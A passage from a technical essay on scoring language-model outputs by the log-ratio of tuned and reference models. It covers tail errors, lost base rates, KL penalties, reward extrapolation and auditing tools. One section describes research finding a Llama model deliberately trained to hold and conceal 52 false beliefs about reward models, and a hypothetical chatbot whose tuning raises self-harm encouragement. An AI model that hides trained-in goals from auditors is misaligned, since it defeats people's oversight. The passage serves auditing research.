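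This helps explain why programs that generate text usually discard improbable tokens before they sample. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) made the practice popular by arguing that these tokens form an "unreliable tail" in a language model's distribution. A reward that ranks every token by its log-ratio relies on the probabilities in that tail.

Rounding adds a smaller error, even between two copies of the same model. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate text quickly and another to compute the updates, and the two round their arithmetic differently. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, show that if rounding changes each token's raw score by at most ε, it changes the log-probability of a token with probability p by at most about 2ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.02 for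 a very rare one. The fast program is also more likely to sample a rare token if it overestimates that token's probability, so the rare tokens in its samples tend to be overestimated.

The bound is nearly the same at 10⁻⁴ as at 10⁻¹², so rounding errors of this size could not produce the junk string's score. Such errors can still harm training when they add up over many tokens. When Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, training collapsed early without any correction but stayed stable when they excluded all tokens less than about two millionths as probable as the most likely one. Their reward was for correct answers and involved no log-ratio.

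Larger models might be expected to have more reliable tails. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give a reason to expect slow progress. In a simplified model of language, they calculate the chance of generating a token that occurred only once in training. With m training tokens it shrinks as

m^(1/α − 1)

where α measures how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. For ordinary text α is close to 1, which makes the exponent close to 0, because more data always brings in new rare words. For code α is about 1.5, and the exponent is −1/3.

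Cao and colleagues then compared models of up to 72 billion parameters on a related measure, the gap between a model's average uncertainty about its own text and its average loss on human text. The gap shrank as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, roughly as predicted. At an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data. This evidence is indirect, since they measured whole passages and only suspect that rare tokens are the cause. The newest models they tested, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, are also well behind today's best.

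None of these studies measured the error in a ratio of two trained models, which could be smaller. A tuned model usually starts as a copy of its reference, and any errors the two share cancel in the ratio. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning lowers a model's uncertainty, so tuning probably makes most junk outputs less likely.

Choosing the highest ratio works against this because it selects the exceptions. Suppose the errors in the log-ratio are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among 85,517 tokens, the number Christian and colleagues could compare between Gemma and Llama, the largest error would be about 4.4, far above the rare claim's 2.30. If tuning lowered all the junk by one unit, the highest junk score would still be 3.4.

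Christian and colleagues report a similar problem in real models, where raw log-ratios can be large for "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce. The problem remains even when one model is trained from a copy of the other. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer certain questions with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. Ranking tokens by raw log-ratio did not put all ten words in the top ten, although ranking by some adjusted scores did.

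### The lost base rate

"I don't know" beats the correct answer with no help from errors or ceilings. Its probability doubled, while that of the correct answer rose by half. To get back from the log-ratio to the tuned model's log-probability, one has to add log π_ref:

- Correct answer: 0.41 − 0.92 = −0.51
- "I don't know": 0.69 − 3.00 = −2.30

The correct answer ranks first by a comfortable margin when the base rate is included. The log-ratio alone measures how much tuning changed an output's probability, and even a large change can leave that probability low.

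Won and colleagues prove that the distribution over texts representing the information that tuning added is the ratio π/π_ref, rescaled to sum to 1. By Bayes' rule, this is also what one would believe after the update if every text had been equally probable beforehand, so it leaves out all the reference model's knowledge about which texts are plausible. If the five rows of the example are treated as five texts, the junk string gets 98.6% of this distribution.

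A small synthetic test also used preference data built to represent exactly this added information. A model trained on the data with its plain log-probability as the reward converged to the rescaled ratio. Using its log-ratio to the reference model as the reward instead recovered the intended target, because the reference model restored the base rates.

Whether "I don't know" should rank above the correct answer depends on how the model was tuned. If developers used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and training reached the optimum, the log-ratio recovers the original reward, which did favour "I don't know". But suppose they trained the model to imitate experts, who gave the correct answer 60% of the time and admitted ignorance 10% of the time. "I don't know" then ranks higher only because the reference model used it half as often as the experts did, not because the experts preferred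 it. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the log-ratio can't distinguish them.

### Why a matching KL penalty removes the bias

The best argument against worrying about any of this is that rewards of this kind normally come with a KL penalty, and the penalty can cancel the bias completely. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show this for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives each token. Let π* be the teacher, which is the tuned model in the example, and π the student. Training maximises the average, over the student's own responses, of the reward minus the penalty:

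log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = log π*(y|x) − log π(y|x)

The reference model cancels out, leaving an average of −KL(π‖π*), which is highest when the student matches the tuned model. The student should therefore produce the junk string once in a billion responses, as often as the tuned model does. The string's reward is large, at 6.91, but the penalty also reaches 6.91 once its probability has risen from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, so raising it further gains nothing. The same holds for the other outputs. The objective again accounts for the base rate, and the ceiling makes no difference. The only remaining tail errors are the tuned model's own, which hardly matter at one in a billion.

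This argument is correct, so a high log-ratio for a rare output does not prove that the reward is faulty. But the penalty must use the same reference model and have the same weight as the reward.

Feng and colleagues' method of training a large model on the log-ratio of two small ones doesn't meet the first condition, because the penalty keeps the large model close to its own starting point π₀. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) gives the optimum for this case, which is proportional to π₀ π*/π_ref when the reward and the penalty have equal weight. Suppose the large model starts like the reference model in the example, except that it gives the junk string a probability of 10⁻⁶. The ratio π*/π_ref multiplies that by 1,000, so the optimum produces junk in about 0.1% of responses, a million times as often as the tuned model.

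### Giving the ratio more weight than the penalty

Some developers break the second condition on purpose. Yang and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by a factor λ, and call it reward extrapolation when λ is greater than 1. The aim is a student that goes further than its teacher in the direction the teacher moved from the reference. Training now maximises the average of

λ log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

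This is the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty, with β = 1 and λ log(π*/π_ref) as the reward. Its optimum is therefore the reference probability times the exponential of that reward, divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) π*(y|x)^λ / Z(x)

At λ = 0 the optimum is the reference model and at λ = 1 the tuned model. Above 1, it is the tuned model's probability multiplied by the ratio to the power λ − 1, and rescaled. In the example, the optimum changes as follows:

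| λ | A: correct answer | B: "I don't know" | C: rare claim | D: junk string | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0000001% | 29.9% |
| 1.25 | 63.8% | 11.4% | 0.17% | 0.0000005% | 24.7% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.00008% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 20.6% | 5.2% | 0.05% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 41.6% | 16.4% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 98.6% | 0.003% |

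A mild extrapolation does what its users hope for. It makes the correct answer more common, mostly at the expense of everything else, and leaves the junk negligible. The junk then takes over abruptly. Output y overtakes output a once λ exceeds

log [π_ref(a) / π_ref(y)] / (r(y) − r(a))

where r is the log-ratio. For the junk string and the correct answer this is 26.7/6.5, or about 4.1.

Considering only one junk string understates the risk of extrapolation, because there are far more junk strings than sensible ones and their probabilities add up. If tuning raised the probability of each of a million junk strings from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, together they would make up 0.1% of the tuned model's output. Their share of the optimum would be about 0.5% at λ = 1.25, but 44% at λ = 2.

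Checking that the log-ratio is accurate on average would not reveal this bias. Fang and colleagues prove that with a fixed λ the optimum can give substantial probability to tokens the teacher rarely predicts, even when the reward's average squared error under the teacher is small. In the example, if the junk string's whole score of 6.91 is an error, its square is 47.7. Weighted by the tuned model's probability of 10⁻⁹, it adds about 0.00000005 to the average. Yet at λ = 4 that error makes the junk string a fifth of the output. *REOPD* (2026) also warns that using one λ for every token can amplify extreme peaks in the reward.

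These figures describe the end point of ideal training, and real training can go wrong sooner. In *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of extrapolation hurt at every λ above 1 they tried, starting at 1.25. They attribute this to noise in the sampled log-ratios.

### Choosing the best of 100 samples

People also use log-ratios to choose among finished responses, without the penalty. Suppose the reference model writes 100 answers to the question, and a program keeps the one with the highest log-ratio. The junk string has a one in ten billion chance of being among the 100 answers, so it has almost no effect. The rare claim appears in 1% of batches, and "I don't know" in 99.4%.

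The program returns "I don't know" if the batch contains it and doesn't contain the rare claim. The probability of this is the chance that all 100 samples avoid the rare claim, minus the chance that they avoid both:

0.9999¹⁰⁰ − 0.9499¹⁰⁰ = 0.990 − 0.006 = 0.984

The correct answer makes up 40% of the samples, so a typical batch has about 40 copies of it. The program discards them all in favour of about five "I don't know" answers. The score is supposed to express the tuned model's preferences, but that model gives the correct answer six times as often as "I don't know". Every probability in this calculation is exact, so better models wouldn't change the result.

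A larger batch makes the choice more extreme:

| Samples | A: correct answer | B: "I don't know" | C: rare claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.6% | 40.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 98.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Choosing the best of 100 answers moves the output much further from the reference model than tuning did. The KL divergence is 2.95 for the chosen answers and 0.13 for the tuned model. A matching penalty would have limited the divergence to 0.13.

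### Where each effect matters

| Effect | When it matters | Do accurate probabilities remove it? | Does a matching KL penalty remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The reference model already gives the best output a high probability, and its rivals were rare | No | Yes |
| Tail error | The candidates include outputs that both models find almost impossible, as in a search through the whole vocabulary or training with a large λ | Yes | Yes, except for the tuned model's own errors |
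| Lost base rate | The log-ratio alone decides between outputs whose reference probabilities differ, and those probabilities carry useful information | No | Yes |

The last condition is easier to meet with short answers than with long ones. For a one-word answer, the reference probability contains much of the model's information about the question. Even an excellent page of text is one of countless ways to make the same points, so its reference probability depends mostly on length and exact wording, and dropping the base rate removes mainly noise.

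## Corrections from word statistics applied to language models

PMI corrections that need only probabilities, not counts, also work on the log-ratio of two models. The most direct test of such scores comes from Christian and colleagues, who were comparing the values of Gemma and Llama and needed to replace the raw log-ratio because it produced junk tokens.

### Eight scores and ten planted words

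They ran the test on the copy of Gemma 2, in its two-billion-parameter version, that they had trained to answer with ten particular words. The words came from a psychological list of terms that express respect for authority: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. They paired each word with 36 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and trained the copy on these 360 examples 50 times. It then answered nine new versions of the question with one of the ten words every time.

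A good score should rank those ten words above the rest of the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues tried eight scores. In the table, p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the copy's, and m is the average of p and q.

| Score | Formula | All ten words in the top ten? |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | log q − log p | No |
| Floor at −20 | max(log q, −20) − max(log p, −20) | No |
| Floor at −10 | max(log q, −10) − max(log p, −10) | Yes |
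| Weighted by the original model | p × (log q − log p) | No |
| Weighted by the tuned model | q × (log q − log p) | Yes |
| Mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR) | m × (log q − log p) | Yes |
| Weighted by the geometric mean | √(pq) × (log q − log p) | No |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [q log(q/m) − p log(p/m)] | Yes |

Weighting the log-ratio by a probability corresponds to multiplying PMI by a pair's count, as some linguists did. The Jensen–Shannon score takes the two terms that are added in a standard distance between distributions and subtracts one from the other.

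Half of the scores may have failed because the floor was too low. A log-probability floor of −20 treats all probabilities below about 2 × 10⁻⁹ as equal, which doesn't stop most junk tokens. A token whose probability rises from that level to 0.00001 still scores 8.5, while a word that rises from 0.001 to 0.1 scores 4.6. A floor of −10 corresponds to a probability of 0.000045, so the first token would score zero.

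Weighting by the original model fails for another reason. If the probability of "compliance" rose from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1, its log-ratio of 16.1 would be multiplied by 10⁻⁸, and it would rank below a word that merely doubled from 0.001 to 0.002. Weighting by the geometric mean has a milder form of the same weakness. Weighting by the tuned model or by the average of the two models gives "compliance" a large score, because one of its two probabilities is large.

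These results come from tests with the chat template used in training, which marks where a user's message begins and ends. Without the matching template, weighting by the tuned model and MWLR tied for best. Christian and colleagues chose MWLR because it treats the two models alike. Swapping the models flips every sign and reverses the ranking, whereas weighting by q alone produces a different ranking depending on which model comes first.

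This test was small and easy. It used one small model, ten words and nine prompts with nearly the same meaning. The copy answered every test prompt with a planted word, so ranking tokens by the copy's probability alone would probably have found the words too, but that score was not among the eight tested. The planted change was also large and affected the model's most common answers, so the test favours scores that are sensitive to such changes. It provides no evidence that MWLR can find a change in rare answers.

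MWLR usually ranks tokens by roughly how many percentage points they gained. Multiplying the log-ratio by the logarithmic mean of p and q gives exactly q − p, and the logarithmic mean always lies between the geometric mean and the ordinary average. For a token that became more likely, MWLR is therefore a little more than its gain in probability, and the geometric version is a little less. Both gaps widen when p and q are far apart.

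When Christian and colleagues used MWLR to compare Llama 3.2 with Gemma 2 on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score towards Llama, at 0.50. The lowest scores were −0.51 for the bold-text marker and −0.39 for "Love". Only five of the 85,517 tokens scored below −0.01. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. This growth is hard to interpret because MWLR also rises when models become more certain of their answers. A word with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 in the two models scores twice as high as one with 0.4 and 0.2, although the log-ratio is the same.

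### The four answers scored again

In the invented example, tuning raised the correct answer (A) from 0.40 to 0.60, "I don't know" (B) from 0.05 to 0.10, a rare claim (C) from 0.0001 to 0.001 and a junk string (D) from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹. The log-ratio ranks them in exactly the opposite order to the tuned model's probabilities. The corrections change this to varying degrees:

| Score | A: correct answer | B: "I don't know" | C: rare claim | D: junk string | Ranking |
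|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.91 | D, C, B, A |
| Negative values set to zero (PPMI) | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.91 | D, C, B, A |
| Floor at −10 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0 | C, B, A, D |
| Divided by −log π (NPMI) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | A, C and D tied, B |
| Reference to the power 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 | A, C and D tied, B |
| MWLR | 0.20 | 0.052 | 0.0013 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | A, B, C, D |

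PPMI changes nothing, since all four answers became more likely and have positive scores.

The floor at −10 removes the junk string because both of its probabilities are below 0.000045. Both probabilities of the rare claim are above that, so it keeps its full score and ranks first. Raising the floor to −7 would reduce the rare claim's score to 0.09, but "I don't know" would then rank first. The correct answer would rank first only if the floor were raised to a probability of about 0.067, which is higher than the probability the reference model gives "I don't know". A floor therefore works well against errors in the tail but does little to correct for the lost base rate.

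Dividing by −log π, the counterpart of NPMI, gives log π_ref / log π − 1, which depends on the ratio of the two probabilities' exponents. The rare claim went from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ and the junk string from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹. Both exponents shrank by a quarter, so the two outputs tie, ahead of "I don't know". The correct answer scores highest because its divisor, −log 0.60, is small. NPMI can't exceed 1 for word pairs, but that limit comes from the joint probability and doesn't apply here. An answer whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 5.6, and the score grows without limit as the tuned probability approaches 1.

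Raising the reference probabilities to the power 0.75 subtracts a quarter of each output's ceiling from its log-ratio. The reduction is 6.91 for the junk string, 2.30 for the rare claim, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0.23 for the correct answer. Renormalizing then adds the same amount to each log-ratio, 0.22 if the remaining texts are treated as a single output. The effect is much larger than for the two word pairs because the reference probabilities here differ by a factor of up to 400 billion instead of 1,000.

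The fix is still fragile, because the junk string would return to first place if its tuned probability were 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁹. Any power below about 0.74 would rank all four answers as the tuned model does, and a power of zero would make the score equal to the tuned model's log-probability. The power determines how much of the base rate is restored, but the right amount can't be determined from the two models' probabilities.

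MWLR restores the tuned model's order. The answers' probabilities rose by 20, 5, 0.09 and practically 0 percentage points. But MWLR measures change, so it can rank a good answer too low if tuning barely changed its probability. If the correct answer had slipped from 0.60 to 0.59, its MWLR would be −0.01, and even the junk string would rank above it. No probability weighting can prevent this, because multiplying a negative log-ratio by a probability leaves it negative.

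### Excluding implausible tokens

Another approach is to exclude improbable tokens first and apply the log-ratio only to the rest. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used this to generate text with a large model, the expert, and a small one, the amateur. Small models are more prone to repeat themselves and drift off topic, so a token with a much higher probability under the expert should be a good continuation. The method searches for the text with the highest log-ratio. If the amateur is the expert with part of the prompt hidden, this amounts to maximising the PMI between prompt and continuation.

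Li and colleagues found that, without a constraint, the highest log-ratio in one passage went to "Net-Message", even though "1961" and "Hawaii" were plausible next tokens. The expert gave "Net-Message" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the log-ratio was 10.6. They also found the opposite error, in which a correct token scored too low. The models split "unicorn" into two tokens, and after "unic" both gave the correct ending a probability of about 0.99. Its log-ratio was therefore 0.0006, lower than that of many bad continuations. Both errors follow from the ceiling and the tail, and they make the raw ratio unusable at almost every step.

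Their plausibility constraint keeps a token only if its probability under the expert is at least a tenth of the most probable token's. This excludes "Net-Message" and also solves the "unicorn" problem. When the top token's probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so the top token is the only candidate and is chosen whatever its ratio.

The constraint was essential. When Li and colleagues removed it, GPT-2 XL produced gibberish, and its score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01 out of 1. Only diversity improved, reaching the maximum of 1.0, because near-random tokens rarely form the same phrase twice.

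In the invented example, the threshold is a tenth of 0.60, or 0.06. The junk string and the rare claim both fall below it. "I don't know" passes with 0.10 and then scores higher than the correct answer, 0.69 to 0.41. The constraint removes the outputs that cause the most extreme scores but doesn't restore the base rate among those that remain. A threshold of a fifth would put the correct answer first, but only because it would remove the other three candidates.

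In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined how much the ratio contributes once the plausibility constraint is in place, using models that describe images. Such models often mention objects that aren't in the picture. Developers have tried to prevent this by comparing the model with a handicapped version of itself, for example one that sees a noisy copy of the image. These methods add the log-ratio to the model's own log-probability, which is the same as reward extrapolation with λ = 2, and also use the plausibility constraint.

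The researchers had three models describe 500 photographs and counted the captions that mentioned at least one absent object. They also tested the constraint without the ratio, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The table gives the percentage of captions with such an error.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
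| Ratio to a version with a noisy image, with constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Ratio to a version with the least informative image parts, with constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The constraint did better alone than with either ratio on Qwen and InternVL. One of the ratios did slightly better than the constraint on LLaVA, but the difference was only 1.6 points on 500 captions and may well be due to chance. Greedy decoding had the lowest error rate on all three models. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the constraint helps because it makes sampling more like greedy decoding, and that the ratio doesn't contribute.

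They then replaced the ratio with random numbers of similar size and kept the constraint. On LLaVA, the error rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4% for the noisy-image method and from 51.8% to 51.5% for the other method. The noisy-image ratio also raised the scores of absent objects in 67% of cases and those of real objects in 61%. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, adding one constant to the score for "yes" gave 86.9% accuracy, higher than any of the three ratio methods. They chose the constant that was most accurate on those same questions, which inflates the result, but a constant can't contain any information about a picture.

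This is strong evidence against the ratio in image captioning, at least for models of this size. It doesn't extend to the stories and articles that Li and colleagues generated, where greedy decoding works badly. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2 XL got stuck in repetition under greedy decoding and scored 0.05 on MAUVE, compared with 0.92 for the contrastive method. Sampling from the 50 most probable tokens, which also excludes the tail, scored 0.79. Nucleus sampling cuts off the tail too, and human raters found the contrastive text more coherent than nucleus-sampled text in 71% of comparisons and less coherent in 20%. So the ratio probably helped there, mainly by penalising repetition, which was worse in the amateur.

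### Averages per token

MWLR doesn't extend to long responses, because the probability of a whole response depends mostly on its length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token response is about 10¹⁵ times less probable than a 50-token response, and its weight shrinks by the same factor. A more common adjustment for long responses is length normalization, which divides the total log-ratio by the number of tokens.

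Averaging the log-ratio over tokens prevents a text from scoring higher just because it is longer. On Wikipedia text, Li and colleagues measured an average log-ratio of 0.62 per token for human writing, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.21 for repetitive text. This order is sensible, whereas plain log-probability wrongly ranks the repetitive text first. At these rates, the total log-ratio would be 177 for 300 tokens of sampled text but only 159 for 256 tokens of human writing, so the total would rank the sampled text higher because of its length.

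Averaging over tokens does little to correct for a single extreme token. Suppose a response of 50 tokens contains "Net-Message", which has a log-ratio of 10.6, and the other 49 tokens score 0.05 each. The total is 13.05 and the average is 0.26. A clean response of the same length that scores 0.10 on every token has a total of 5 and an average of 0.10. It still ranks lower, although its tokens score twice as high as the ordinary tokens in the first response. Averaging never changes the ranking of responses of equal length, because it divides their totals by the same number. When lengths differ, averaging can increase the effect of an extreme token on the ranking, since "Net-Message" adds 1.06 to the average of a ten-token response but only 0.01 to that of a thousand-token response.

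Unequal weights could help in principle. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) gives token t of a response y a weight a_t and writes the implicit reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, as

β |y| Σ_t a_t log [π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)]

where |y| is the number of tokens and y_<t stands for the tokens before token t. If every weight is 1/|y|, this is the ordinary sum. For the clean response to win, the weight of "Net-Message" would have to fall from 2% to below 0.5%. A weighting scheme would do that only if it gave low weights to tokens with extreme log-ratios, and weights that reflect a token's importance to the text needn't do so. Limiting each token's log-ratio before averaging is more reliable, and some training methods do this. A limit of 2 would bring the first response's average down to 0.089, just below the clean one.

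### Rare behaviour that the corrections hide

The corrections that work on the example all work by reducing the influence of improbable outputs, but some improbable outputs matter. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) examined the least probable 1% of tokens in a model's reasoning. These often included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", which a model uses to change course. A probability threshold can exclude these words along with the junk.

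This drawback matters more when the rare output is dangerous. Suppose tuning raises the chance that a chatbot encourages self-harm from 1 in 100 million conversations to 1 in 100,000. With 10 million conversations a day, that means 100 cases a day instead of one every ten days. The log-ratio is 6.91, the same as the junk string's, but the MWLR is only 0.000035. If the same tuning raised the frequency of a certain greeting from 30% of conversations to 40%, the greeting's MWLR would be 0.10, almost 3,000 times as high. Anyone reading the MWLR ranking from the top would see the greeting but probably never reach the self-harm.

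People who audit models for unwanted behaviour therefore tend to use the raw difference or even magnify it. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, addresses the problem that standard evaluations often miss rare behaviour. Its method, now also called logit diff amplification, exaggerates the difference between a model before and after training and samples from the result, so that rare behaviour becomes common enough to observe.

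This uses the same formula as reward extrapolation, π_ref^(1−λ) π*^λ, but for inspection instead of training. In the invented example, λ = 3 raises the rare claim from 0.1% of answers to 5.2%, so an auditor who reads 100 answers will probably find it. Negative values of λ go past the reference model, away from π*. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses negative values to bring back failures that tuning suppressed. It also warns that the same strength can produce a large change for one pair of models and a small one for another, and recommends the KL divergence from the base model as the common scale.

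Low-probability tokens are still a problem for auditors, though. At λ = 5, the example yields 98.6% junk. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that if the tokens of interest are far down in the distribution, the strength needed to bring them out may also make the text incoherent. Their method takes the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts and finds, at each of these 30,000 positions, the 100 tokens whose scores tuning raised the most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists, without generating any text.

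They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. The token "chocolate" was in the top 100 at 12.5% of positions, although the web texts had nothing to do with the training. If the boosts were random, any given token in Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would be in the top 100 at fewer than 0.1% of positions. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

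Counting restores evidence that a formula made only of probabilities lacks. An error in one token's tail probability can produce a huge log-ratio at one position, but it adds only one to the count, whereas a token that tuning systematically promoted is counted at many positions. In a smaller model trained on false facts about baking, "cake" got a boost at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions. Kocher and colleagues report that taking the mean or median of the differences often gave noisy results or none. Their method, like the linguists' minimum counts, filters out flukes without removing everything improbable.

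It still missed most of the hidden beliefs, even though the researchers knew what to look for. An auditor who didn't might not see why "chocolate" mattered, especially since the list also contained "XYZ" and "for". The results also depend on the choice of texts. One belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared when the texts were multilingual. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* argues more generally that comparing models on a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences, and proposes AI agents that write their own prompts to search for them.

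### Reward models that favour common words

An explicit reward model, a separately trained scorer, doesn't divide by a reference probability, so the arithmetic behind rare-event bias doesn't apply to it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found that such models tend to have the opposite bias, giving higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions asking for the greatest, best or worst thing ever.

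| Question | Models that score frequent words higher | The same, after controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The second column is necessary because positive words are more frequent in English, and a positive word is a good answer to two of the three questions. This seems to explain most of the effect for "best", but it can't explain the effect for "worst", where the number of models with the bias rose slightly. Christian and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the pretrained language models on which developers build reward models. The bias is only a tendency and has odd exceptions. For example, one reward model based on Gemma placed "sonder", a word coined in 2012, among its top answers for the greatest thing ever, just behind "Love".

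A preference for common words would add to the effect of a KL penalty. Under the penalty, the best model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). If the reward r contains an unintended term c log π_ref, they become proportional to π_ref^(1 + c/β) exp(r′/β), where r′ is the rest of the reward. The reference model in the example makes the correct answer eight times as likely as "I don't know". With c/β = 0.5 and otherwise equal rewards, the correct answer would become about 23 times as likely as "I don't know". A common wrong answer would be favored in the same way. Christian and colleagues suggest that this bias may contribute to the generic style of public chatbots, but they studied only the reward models, not the chatbots trained with them.

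## What happens when models are trained on the ratio

Ranking a whole vocabulary by log-ratio picks out the worst errors among its rare tokens. These errors affect training less if the model learns only from its own responses, as in on-policy distillation, because an output it never writes receives no reward, however high its log-ratio.

To see how strong this filter is, suppose a model has a separate adjustable score for each possible output. One step of reinforcement learning then changes the score of output y, on average, in proportion to

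π(y|x) × [r(x, y) − average reward]

In the invented example, if the model starts as a copy of the reference model and its reward is the log-ratio, the average reward is −0.14. The changes are therefore proportional to 0.22 for the correct answer, 0.04 for "I don't know", 0.0002 for the rare claim and 7 × 10⁻¹² for the junk string. The log-ratio alone ranks the four in the opposite order. Sampling multiplies each reward by that output's probability, which restores the base rate, at least at the start of training.

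*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine learning conference, proves a similar bound for reinforcement learning from human feedback and for DPO. The update for an answer shrinks at least in proportion to the answer's probability. The paper treats this as a defect, because a model can't learn a correct answer that it almost never gives, but the same property also keeps the model from learning rare junk answers.

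### When sampling stops protecting the model

The filter works better on any single rare token than on rare tokens as a group. In the experiments on reward extrapolation by Yang and colleagues, a training run had 50 steps with 1,024 responses each, and a response could have up to 16,384 tokens, so a run sampled at most 839 million tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻¹² at every position has less than one chance in a thousand of appearing in such a run. But if 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary each had that probability, they could be expected to appear up to 84 times in total.

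A large λ makes each such appearance more harmful. The training signal for a sampled token is

[log π* − log π] + (λ − 1) [log π* − log π_ref]

where π* is the teacher and π the student. The first bracket falls to zero as the student catches up with the teacher. The second never changes, so a token with a high log-ratio keeps earning a reward after the student has matched the teacher, and its probability goes on rising until the first bracket is negative enough to cancel the second.

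Sampling also stops helping once the model has drifted. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on its own samples, using the log-ratio of its current version to its pretrained base as the reward, without a KL penalty. The ratio was recomputed after every round, so any habit the model picked up raised the reward for that habit. The average response shrank from 1,753 tokens to 30 by round 100 and to 6 by round 180. In the final test, the model gave 10,560 answers of 5 to 13 tokens each, and none was correct. Near the start of each round, this reward pushes the model in exactly the direction that increases its KL divergence from the base, so it acts as a KL penalty with the sign reversed.

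Long responses may cause a milder version of the problem. Feng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the log-ratio of two other small models. It solved 48.8% of problems from two mathematics competitions when they cut off its training responses after about 2,000 tokens, and 45.6% when they allowed 6,000. They suggest that the log-ratio is large but unreliable late in a long response, where the text is unfamiliar to both scoring models. They also suggest that a weak KL penalty can have the same effect by letting the trained model produce text that both scoring models rate as improbable. In their experiments, a higher average log-ratio did not reliably go with better test results, which fits this account, but they didn't measure the error in the ratio directly.

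Sampling gives no protection if the training text comes from a fixed dataset, as it usually does in DPO, or if the loss covers tokens that the student did not sample.

### Going further than the teacher

When λ = 1, the reference model cancels out, so on-policy distillation simply trains the student to match the teacher. Yang and colleagues tested other values. They used reinforcement learning to make two teachers from a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, one for mathematics and one for programming. Fresh copies of the original model then learned from each teacher, with the original as the reference. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

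| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

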